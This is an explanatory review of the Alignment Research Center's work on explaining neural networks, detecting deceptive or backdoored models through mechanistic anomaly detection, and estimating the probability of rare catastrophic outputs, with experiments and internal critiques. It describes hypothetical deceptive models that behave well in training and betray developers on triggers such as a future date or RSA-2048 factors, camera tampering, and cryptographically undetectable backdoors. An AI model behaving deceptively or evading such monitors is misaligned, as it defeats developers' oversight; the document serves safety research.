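*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a 2025 post by a reader who leans towards thinking the conjecture false, points out that refuting it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. If NP equalled coNP, a V that makes no mistakes would exist, and the conjecture would be true. A refutation would be a major achievement, since both questions date from the 1970s and were still open when ARC published its conjecture. The post also shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% for circuits that lack property P can be raised as close to 100% as one likes, though V may then need far more time. ARC found this stronger version plausible too.

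Another reader noticed a further problem with concrete counterexamples. If someone proves that every circuit in some infinite family has property P, that proof could serve as the advice for each of them, so V could accept them all. A refutation would have to show, without producing such a family, that every possible V fails on some circuit.

ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. ARC still hopes to find a specific V that people would have good reason to believe in.

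Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation by early December 2026, although AI systems settled many open problems that year, including one of ARC's. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a stronger form of ARC's matching sampling principle. They checked the counterexample with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and concluded that it does not refute weaker conjectures such as the matching sampling principle itself.

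In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose bringing the conjecture closer to neural networks by using wide networks with random weights in place of circuits. They show that the outputs of such networks on different inputs are nearly independent if the nonlinear function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. A suitably shifted ReLU meets this condition, but the usual ReLU does not. Such a network could replace the random shuffle as the baseline against which a striking property would stand out.

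### Explanations that exist and explanations one can find

Even a proof of the conjecture would leave open how to find the advice. Gowers illustrates the difference between checking and finding with the number 35,873,023, which is the product of two primes. Anyone given the primes can check them with one multiplication, but finding them takes much more work.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano treats whether explanations exist and how hard they are to find as separate questions. He calls it philosophically bold to think that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but believes it is very likely true. His reason, which is close to Gowers's, is that in essentially every surprising case, people eventually understood enough for their analysis to roughly agree with the experiment. For example, simulated billiard balls may unexpectedly gather on one side of the table, or a search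 method that ought to work 1% of the time may work 99% of the time.

Trained networks are the obvious exception. Anyone can run GPT-5.6 and measure how often it solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but nobody can predict that rate from its weights. Christiano thinks networks are more complex than the systems people have explained before, but not different in kind.

The explanations could also be very large. ARC expects an explanation of a language model's low loss to include facts the model learned from its data, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

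Christiano thinks it much less likely that explanations can be found with a practical amount of computation. He hopes that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found thousands of interesting patterns by hand and explained them by hand. Training finds more complicated patterns by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights, so perhaps gradient descent could find their explanations too, if researchers knew how to set up the search. He puts the chance of this below 50%. When a commenter called it a bet on P = NP, he agreed that it might well fail but said that the two were not really related. One difference is that P = NP would cover the hardest cases of a vast range of problems, whereas ARC needs explanations only for networks that training can produce.

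The history of mathematics is better evidence that explanations exist than that they are easy to find. Mathematicians tend to work on problems where they expect to make progress, so the patterns they have explained by hand are probably easier to explain than average. Gradient descent selects only for low loss, so a network with low loss could be far harder to explain than it was to train.

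## Could explanations reveal what a model hides?

Even if every network has an explanation that somebody can find, ARC still needs a way to use it to catch a model that hides something. ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags inputs on which a model's output looks normal but comes from an unusual mechanism. It set this out in November 2022 as a route to eliciting latent knowledge, and hoped it would also work against deceptive alignment.

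### The normal reason for a safe diamond

In the vault story, the method starts with scenes in which the predicted footage shows a safe diamond and people are sure the diamond really was safe. These predictions share a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, the views from different cameras fit together, and the object barely changes over time. The first step is to find an explanation π of why the predictor's weights so often produce that pattern on inputs like these. "Training made it match reality" isn't enough, because it explains where the weights came from but not how they produce the output.

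In the second step, someone proposes a new plan and the predicted footage again shows a safe diamond. The detector checks whether π also explains this prediction, and flags the plan if it does not.

Suppose the predictor resembles a simulation of physics. Then π might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from frame to frame. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the pictures match but the atoms have changed, so π no longer applies. If the robber feeds the cameras a false picture, the light from the atoms no longer affects what they show. ARC thinks even a copy perfect to the last atom would fail the test. Atoms in a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here an enormous disturbance happens to end in the same arrangement.

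Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while ARC's version looks for inputs that the network processes in an unusual way. These may include harmless-looking inputs and exclude odd ones. This might help with deception, as in the example of the hypothetical network that secretly cares about paperclips. During training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. During the robot rebellion, its answers vary for strategic reasons. If the detector can distinguish these two causes, developers can shut the network down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC granted that this may not be enough if even a brief shutdown would be a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

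### Which reasons count as normal?

A real network probably has many reasons for predicting a safe diamond, and tampering may be one of them even in training, with a small probability. To allow for this, ARC picks a number ε larger than the total probability of the bad reasons. Any group of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the safe-looking predictions might then be the full set of good ones. The detector searches these groups for one that fails to explain a new input, and flags the input if it finds one.

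Suppose stable atoms account for 60% of the safe-looking predictions, a crude rule that still scenes stay still accounts for 39.9%, and tampering accounts for 0.1%. With ε at 0.5%, every qualifying group must include the first two reasons but can leave out tampering. The detector therefore passes inputs that rely on the atoms or the rule and flags tampering, although nobody specified which reasons were bad. The scheme fails if ε is one in a billion and the network has a billion equally common reasons, because the detector can then leave out any one of them and so flags harmless inputs too. The scheme also requires explanations that split into natural parts, like the terms of a sum.

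ARC was more worried that the detector would flag good behaviour that is new. If the training scenes include no attempted robberies and the AI later stops a robber with a clever trap, the diamond stays safe for an unfamiliar reason, and the detector may treat the trap like tampering. Such false alarms might be tolerable when checking for deceptive alignment, since people could inspect every unfamiliar case.

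For the vault, ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond being there. They still agree for that reason when a trap stops the robber, even though the diamond is safe for a new reason. When a robber fakes both readings, they agree because of the robber's plan. So the detector should flag cases where the readings agree for an unusual reason, but not cases where only the reasons for the individual readings are new. This looked feasible for simple explanations like those covariance propagation uses, but ARC put the idea aside until it knew what explanations would look like.

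### Primes and their impostors

The plan also assumes that a computer can tell two mechanisms apart in a reasonable time. In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* tested this assumption on prime numbers.

Fermat's test for whether n is prime picks a random whole number a below n and computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. The number 15 fails with a = 2, because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all happen to divide 560. So the test gives the same result whether a number passes because it is prime or because of a coincidence like this one.

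Someone who knew only this test and had a computer search for a "prime" with some rare extra property might end up with a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans with safe-looking footage might end up with tampering, if it uses a predictor whose computation gives no usable sign of the difference. One reader objected that this would be a lack of ability, not a failure of alignment, since the AI could not tell the difference either. ARC replied that the AI only has to keep trying plans until one looks good, which doesn't require telling the difference.

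Better tests separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so this is not a true counterexample, and ARC knew of none. But mathematicians had Fermat's test long before they found an efficient test without this weakness in the 1970s, so finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee finding a way to recognize it. ARC estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If the claim is false, anomaly detection alone cannot elicit latent knowledge. Training an honest reporter wouldn't work either, because gradient descent cannot find a reporter that makes distinctions no efficient program can make.

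### A game with a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and almost normally elsewhere. ARC had recommended backdoors as a test for anomaly detection because it is easy to check whether a detector works on them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the test into a game:

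1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a function f, with outputs 0 or 1, from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must work out which. The defender can see the function's full description.

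Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take any two functions that nearly agree and use either as the backdoored version of the other, so the defender could do no better than guess.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, its best chance of winning depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights. The defender's best chance is either one half or 1 minus a constant times VC dimension × ε, whichever is larger.

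The winning strategy is to learn a fresh function from random samples of the suspect one, repeat this many times, and take a majority vote on the output. The samples rarely include an input on which f and f* disagree, so the copies resemble f. If ε is one in a million, the VC dimension is 1,000, and each copy is learned from about 200,000 samples, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

A defender who must work in polynomial time can still win for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues proved that such a defender cannot win for polynomial-size circuits, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour. If two circuits of the same size behave identically,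 no efficient observer can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. In 2021, cryptographers showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

The attacker starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input, and obfuscates it to get f. To build f*, the attacker uses a "punctured" key, which works on every input except the trigger, writes the wrong bit for the trigger into the circuit, and obfuscates the result. If the attacker had written in the right bit, the circuit would behave exactly like f, so the obfuscation would hide the change. The punctured key doesn't help an efficient defender work out which bit is right. Such a defender therefore does almost no better than a coin toss at telling f from f*, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

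Neural networks can compute essentially anything circuits can, so no efficient method can recognize every possible trigger from a trained network's weights. Detection is even harder when the trigger isn't supplied. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* cites a 2022 construction by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who planted backdoors in models so that no efficient inspection of the weights could distinguish them from clean ones. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything so precise, but ARC still treats the theorem as a warning because trained networks are already obscure in a looser sense. It adds that a defender with the attacker's original key could easily spot the trigger. Someone who watched a network being trained might have a similar advantage, which is one reason for ARC's later plan to monitor training.

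The success with unlimited computing time offers limited reassurance about deceptive models. A deceptive model would misbehave when it inferred that training was over, rather than on a random trigger, and a copy trained from scratch might become deceptive in the same way. ARC thinks defences that examine how a function computes its output might do better, but its main example is very simple.

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits until it reaches an answer. The defender counts the questions. A uniformly random input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching any particular answer 30 questions deep. If a backdoor affects few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep answer in either f or f*. A small tree rarely sends a random input that deep, so a high count is a good sign of a trigger.

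The obvious extension to logical formulas is to check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from the original on a single input, the trigger, but on random inputs every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. No gate receives an unusual combination on the trigger, so a detector has to examine how the gates work together.

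### Language models that play two characters

Erik Jenner and several collaborators proposed to complement ARC's theory with experiments on increasingly hard benchmarks, without first defining what a "reason" is. EleutherAI, a research group, had published such a benchmark in December 2023. It trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". The rule sometimes gives the correct answer, so the answers alone don't show whether the model is using it. The task is to detect when the model is using the rule, given only examples of "Alice:" prompts.

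A detector could do well on the first version using only the name, so Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used sixteen names for each character in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on topics such as capital cities, city populations and arithmetic. The trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The detectors then had to sort the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each kind.

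A typical detector recorded the network's internal values on the trusted examples and measured how far a new prompt's values were from the average, allowing for the usual spread. Other detectors estimated how much the output depended on each part of the network, or counted internal features that had never been active on trusted data. The team scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random Bob example looks more anomalous than a random Alice example. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

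The best detectors averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Both could learn from the unlabelled test examples, and detectors without them did somewhat worse. On Llama's tasks outside arithmetic, no detector's average reached 0.8, and many were close to chance. In a comparison on Mistral, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task but one. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector works across all models and tasks. They left out the cases in which a model never learned to behave like Bob, so the averages cover only cases where there was an anomaly to detect.

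The Mistral detector scored 0.93 even on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so it was detecting more than wrong answers, possibly which kind of character was in the prompt. None of these detectors uses an explanation in ARC's sense, since they all measure statistical distance or train a simple classifier on the network's internal values. The experiments show that crude methods sometimes detect an unusual mechanism, but because Bob isn't trying to hide, they provide little evidence about a model that conceals one.

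### Doubts from inside ARC

David Matolcsi worked as a theorist at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and became very sceptical of its plans. He published his objections in 2025, with ARC's support. His main worry was that nobody had any idea what the detection algorithm would look like, which also made the other objections hard to argue about.

He thought false alarms would be constant. For example, if a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI defends the diamond with its own swarm, it is unclear whether the diamond is safe for the usual reason. His colleagues agreed that the method would flag this case. They expected false alarms only in cases about this outlandish, while he suspected that a new type of drill would be enough to cause one.

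In response, ARC proposed using the fragility of tampering to detect it. If we delete half of an honest AI's actions, a robber may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If the AI fakes the footage instead, deleting half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. So if the predictor gives incoherent footage for some subset of the actions, that is a sign of tampering.

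Matolcsi liked the idea but doubted that it needed heuristic arguments. The proposal also goes wrong when the robber attacks the cameras. If we deleted half the actions of an honest AI that was defending them, some cameras would be left unprotected and the footage would be incoherent, although the AI did nothing wrong. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. The proposal may also miss an AI that hires people to do the tampering, since deleting part of the hiring may mean that no tampering happens. Christiano accepted in 2026 that delegation is a problem, at least when an AI builds another AI. He replied that ARC's methods would not guarantee that the new system was aligned, and could only offer the AI the same techniques that they offer human researchers.

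Matolcsi's objection about deception seems the hardest to answer. A deceptive model serves the same long-term aims when it behaves well in training and when it later betrays its developers, so on a broad description it acts for its usual reason in both cases. A narrow description would separate the two, as ARC's 2022 account does by treating the decision to be honest as part of the normal mechanism, but narrow descriptions also cause false alarms. He saw no reason to expect any description to avoid both problems, and ARC has not offered one that does.

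ARC often worked on an easier version of the problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answers. The detector must notice when a fast, untrusted model would disagree with the trusted one, which it cannot run. This defines what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi doubted that it helps the detector find one. A chess network and a program that searches every possible continuation often choose the same move, yet it is hard to imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search.

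Another ARC researcher replied that false alarms were among the objections he found most serious, though Christiano still seemed to think all of them could be solved. He saw anomaly detection mainly as a proof of concept that ARC might revise. The real goal was a theory of explanation that applied convincingly to neural networks, which he expected to be useful for something.

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center had moved further away from anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* marks it as an optional part of ARC's plan. Its author writes that anomaly detection would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold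 while they try to understand why models achieve low loss. The main plan now is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until that estimate is acceptably small, which does not require deciding whether any particular output was produced for the normal reason.

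## Can the probability of a rare, dangerous output be estimated?

In November 2025, Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center described a simple way to train a model against an estimate of how often it would cause a catastrophe. Developers first build a catastrophe detector C, a program that outputs 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. C might consist of trusted models that investigate each output at length. The developers then adjust the distribution of inputs x to raise the average value of C(M(x)), which is the model M's probability of a catastrophe, while adjusting M to lower it.

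A clever enough model might fool the detector. Even with a perfect detector, developers would still have to measure its average output. Random samples would nearly always miss a rare catastrophe, so they would give training no signal for avoiding one.

Neyman's example shows how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose C outputs 1 exactly when three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of M and the inputs shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly takes about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating each condition separately takes about a million, or three million in total. The smaller number is enough only because the conditions are independent. If the same inputs triggered all three, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

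### Triggers that nobody can produce

Developers usually deal with rare failures by adversarial training, in which a red team (people or programs that attack the model) looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and the developers train the model on those inputs. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes several ways this can fail. Users may try inputs that the red team never considered, attackers may search harder than the red team did, and a model may behave well on any input that looks like a test.

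In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet, and misbehaves only if it is. To trigger this, a red team would need convincing documents from 2032, and a capable model would probably detect inconsistencies in forged ones. With a good estimator, the red team would only have to describe a distribution that includes some convincing documents. It could, for example, pick the president's name and other unknown details at random. Almost every sample would still look fake, but the estimator might find three neurons that each check one detail, determine that the model misbehaves when all three fire, and work out how often that would happen. Training could then remove the behaviour even though nobody had ever seen it.

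Rough estimates could be enough. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a benign model to take by chance, whereas a deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. The deceptive model should therefore have a much higher probability of catastrophe, even if both probabilities are tiny. This only works if the detector for catastrophic actions has very few false alarms. If harmless outputs trigger it more often than the deceptive model makes that mistake, the two models will look the same.

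### Estimating without examples

In its 2024 post, ARC proposed treating M and C as one network and applying covariance propagation, which fits a bell curve to the possible activations (internal values) of each layer in turn. The last layer would give the probability that C outputs 1. The method doesn't require finding an input that causes a catastrophe.

ARC considered this framework fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. Thomas Read gave an example of the first. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 0 or 1 equally often and looks random. One layer of a network computes h(x) and passes it on along with x. The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. But the bell curve for the middle layer cannot capture how h(x) depends on x, so the algorithm treats the two results as independent coin flips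 and estimates 0.5. To get the right answer, it would have to detect that the two layers perform the same computation.

The other flaw concerns combinations of activations that no real input can produce. If the summary allows them, it will predict that a network's internal consistency checks sometimes fail, when they never do. If it rules them out, every estimate is the exact probability for some set of real inputs, so the method, like a red team, has to find a catastrophic input before it can give an estimate above zero. ARC's tentative answer was to keep only summary statistics, such as means and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution could have them.

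ARC also considered modelling each layer's activations as built from independent features. But a feature representing lethality, for example, may matter a great deal for catastrophes and hardly at all on typical inputs, so a method that models typical behaviour may not learn it. One reader doubted that any such method could track enough correlations without too much computation. The post's author replied that ARC aimed to track only the correlations that training had selected, and agreed that the whole plan was fairly unlikely to work as hoped.

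### An experiment on small language models

A month later, ARC published its first experiments on the problem. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined low probability estimation as the task of efficiently estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from a distribution D,

when this probability is too small for random sampling. They studied a very simple case. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and here always outputs the token with the highest score. The "catastrophe" is that it outputs one particular token t. The task is therefore to estimate how often t gets the highest score.

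The models were tiny transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with one, two and four layers. They had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and were trained on web text and Python code.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, each producing texts of 21 to 34 tokens. They included random hexadecimal characters, Spanish tokens, sequences of Python tokens ending in a colon, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Apart from fixed parts such as the final colon, each token was drawn independently, so most texts were gibberish. The team developed its methods on four distributions and tested the finished versions on the other four, with similar results.

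To find the true probabilities, the team ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution. It then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. (For the hexadecimal texts, the two larger models had fewer than 256 such tokens.) For the rarest tokens, the measured probability is based on only about four occurrences, so it could easily be off by half. Each estimation method could use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs, which is too few for random sampling to give useful estimates for most of these tokens.

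The score for an estimate q of a true probability p was the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. The loss depends only on the ratio of p to q, so a mistake on a one-in-a-billion token counts as much as the same relative mistake on a more common one. The loss is higher for underestimates than for overestimates by the same factor. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7.

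Several methods often output zero, an estimate that would have an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's estimates through a formula, ax^c + b, with constants chosen to minimize the loss. To avoid overfitting, they scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens. They used the best constant guess as a stand-in for random sampling.

### Two ways to search and two ways to extrapolate

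Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target token more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose only one input produces the target token, and its probability is one in a million under the original distribution and one in two under the new one. Each time that input is drawn, it counts as two millionths of a hit, so the average over many draws approaches the correct probability of one in a million.

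Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the odds of each token at each position separately:

1. Draw 256 inputs from the current distribution.
2. Compute the gradient of the target token's logit on each input. This shows roughly how much the logit would rise if a given position held a given token.
3. Average the gradients, giving less weight to those from older batches, and make the helpful tokens more likely.
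4. Repeat this 256 times, with a corrected estimate from every batch, and output the average of the estimates.

ITGIS misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when the logit is high only if the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs instead. It is designed to visit each input in proportion to p(x)·exp(s(x)/T), where p(x) is the input's original probability, s(x) is the target token's logit, and T controls how strongly the method favours high logits. It takes a random walk through the possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that produces these proportions in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that get past a model's safety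 training. After a warm-up period, MHIS reweights the inputs it visits to correct for favouring high logits, as in other importance sampling.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extends it to rare cases. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is the closest to ARC's ideas. Just before the model's last step, its state on an input is a list of 512 numbers, and each token's logit is a weighted sum of them. QLD records this list for 65,536 random inputs and changes the coordinates so that the 512 values are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then finds the direction in which the smallest shift from the average would make the model output the target token, and splits each recorded list into a part *a* along this direction and a remainder *b*.

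The parts a and b are uncorrelated by construction. QLD also assumes that they are independent, so that any a could have occurred with any b. The 65,536 recorded lists then give about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token. For each b, the values of a that would produce the target token form a single interval, so QLD can count them quickly using a sorted list instead of checking every combination.

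Recombining the parts helps most when a and b contribute equally to the rare output. QLD then needs about the square root of the usual number of samples. For a one-in-a-billion token, that is roughly 32,000 instead of a billion. If the output depends on a alone, recombining doesn't help.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, measures how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit on each input, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and estimates how often the gap would shrink to zero. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with a few fitted constants.

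### Why searching did better

The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD (bell curve) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD (recombined activations) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (separate tokens) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (random walk) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

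Both search methods beat QLD on all three models, and GLD was barely better than a constant guess. QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the Spanish tokens on the one-layer model. Even the best results were rough. An estimate about ten times too high or four times too low would have a loss of 1.5. Using the squared error of the logarithm as the loss led to the same conclusions.

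QLD and ITGIS got worse as the models got deeper, while MHIS held up. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on how tokens interact. QLD's main problem was its assumption that a and b are independent. Given many more samples than its budget allowed, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind the search methods. More samples would eventually have fixed an uneven split between a and b, so the remaining error must come from dependence between them.

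This is a negative result for ARC's purposes, as Matolcsi has pointed out. The gap may be larger than measured, since ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) mentions more advanced sampling methods that might have done better still. ARC didn't implement them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

ARC still prefers activation extrapolation because the search methods have to find an input that triggers the rare output. Training a model to lower the search methods' estimates amounts to ordinary adversarial training, with the same blind spots. The standard example is SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so a search would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate, 1 in 2²⁵⁶. None of the eight test distributions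 contained a trigger nearly that hard to find. The experiment therefore shows that searching works better when it can find triggers, but not whether ARC's approach would work in the cases it is meant for.

QLD is also a weak test of heuristic arguments, because it uses only the last layer of the model and learns the distributions of a and b from samples, whereas an argument in ARC's sense would trace how the earlier layers produce the output. Both the inputs and the outputs tested were unrealistic. Developers could filter out a single dangerous token, but the dangerous behaviours they worry about involve long texts or series of actions.

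### Work since 2024

In his October 2025 talk, Hilton said that black-box methods, which search without analysing the network's internals, were ahead. By then ARC had returned to simpler problems, mostly networks with random weights, where it has since produced estimates that beat sampling. Hilton warned that trained models would be much harder, because a method has to find all the structure that training created.

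Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the 2024 version of the problem, again with models of one, two and four layers. They objected to the fitted formula that Wu and Hilton had applied to the estimates before scoring, because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which aren't available in practice. The search methods often find no triggering input for the rarest tokens, so the formula probably helped them most, by replacing their estimates of zero with a sensible default. The 2024 ranking may therefore place the search methods too high.

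Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also proposed a new method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting. It starts with a population of activations drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's real ones, in which extreme values are more likely than under a bell curve. It sets a threshold for how close an activation must be to producing the target token and discards those that fall below it. It then copies the survivors and moves them at random while keeping them fairly typical and above the threshold. It raises the threshold and repeats until the survivors produce the token. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. If half survived each time, thirty rounds would correspond to a probability of about one in a billion.

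The best method depended on the loss. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the strongest older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates far more, as the Itakura–Saito loss does, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency might suit a safety audit, where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, but it means that QLD's good scores come partly from bias. The new method drops QLD's assumption of independence, but it also works only on the final layer, and its estimates are only as good as its fitted distribution.

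Other researchers have studied rare harmful answers from models that choose their words partly at random, so that the same question occasionally gets a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that creates unsafe versions of a model, which give harmful answers more often, and uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original would give them. This may be more useful than ARC's approach for today's chatbots, which answer an enormous number of questions. But it estimates the risk for a given question, so it wouldn't reveal a trigger that nobody had thought to test.

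### Matolcsi's objections

In one of his 2025 posts, on low probability estimation, Matolcsi distinguished two uses for the estimates. They could be used to predict how often a deployed model will misbehave, or only as a quantity to minimize in training.

Matolcsi doubted that the predictions would be much good. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two out of 10,000 sampled prompts. Presuming the properties are independent gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or one in 125 billion. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others. That relation depends on the people who write prompts, and analyzing the model's weights wouldn't necessarily reveal it. ARC says its estimates need only reflect what the model has learned about such relations. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but he pointed out that a model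 probably hasn't learned how often it will be provoked into misbehaving, so the estimates would be of little use for ordinary failures.

He thought that using the estimates for training was more promising and that much simpler tools than ARC's might already help. But someone would still have to describe distributions that include realistic triggers, which he expected to be very hard. Training against an unreliable estimate could also teach the model to lower the estimate without removing the danger.

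His most striking objection uses an old example of Christiano's. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but the developers can't produce them in advance. Any input distribution they write down would include the right factors with only an astronomically small probability, so the estimated risk would be correct but far too small to affect training.

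ARC had acknowledged this sort of case in 2024, and another ARC researcher later named such "lost in the noise" estimates as one of the objections he took most seriously. As a partial answer, Hilton has suggested defining a distribution by a property, such as all inputs that SHA-256 turns into a long string of zeros, without being able to produce any of them. The same method might work for the factors of RSA-2048, but only if the developers had already guessed that those factors were the trigger.

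Above all, Matolcsi doubted that low probability estimation could work at all on real models. By 2025 he could cite only two results, the 2024 experiments and a theorem about a toy problem. He had worked on the theorem himself and thought it had little practical relevance. He asked readers to imagine giving ChatGPT ten random English words and estimating the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". So many unlikely stories could end that way that he considered a reliable estimate impossible. If the model can search the web, the estimate also has to cover what it might find. Hilton agreed in his talk that a useful method would have to handle long outputs and models that run other programs, and said this sounded "kind of scarily ambitious".

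ARC usually replies that such precision isn't needed, because an estimator only needs as much information as the model or its training process has. Its 2024 post gives the example of a model that causes a catastrophe whenever its input solves a certain logic puzzle. Counting the puzzle's solutions is probably infeasible. The average number of solutions for such puzzles is a reasonable estimate if the puzzle was chosen at random, but it would be far too low if training selected the puzzle for having many solutions. In that case, though, the training process must have contained the information needed to select it, and an estimator run alongside training could use that information too.

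Matolcsi said that after more than a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what it means to know as much as the training process. If it means extracting the probability that a scheming model uses when it plans, he thought this was just the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano gave a more definite answer in 2026, saying that an estimator should learn simple facts about the training data, roughly the ones the model learned, and then derive the model's behaviour from those facts and its weights. He expected the derivation to be the hard part, and wanted to try it first on models in fully defined settings such as a Python interpreter, where there are no outside facts to learn.

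## Why did ARC make beating random sampling its goal?

For three years ARC worked on estimators without an agreed test of whether an estimate was good enough. In its experiments on language models, its method did better than a constant guess but worse than the search methods, and it was hard to say what score would have counted as success. In November 2025 Neyman announced that ARC's new goal was to beat random sampling, and wrote that it previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress".

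### Counting surprise

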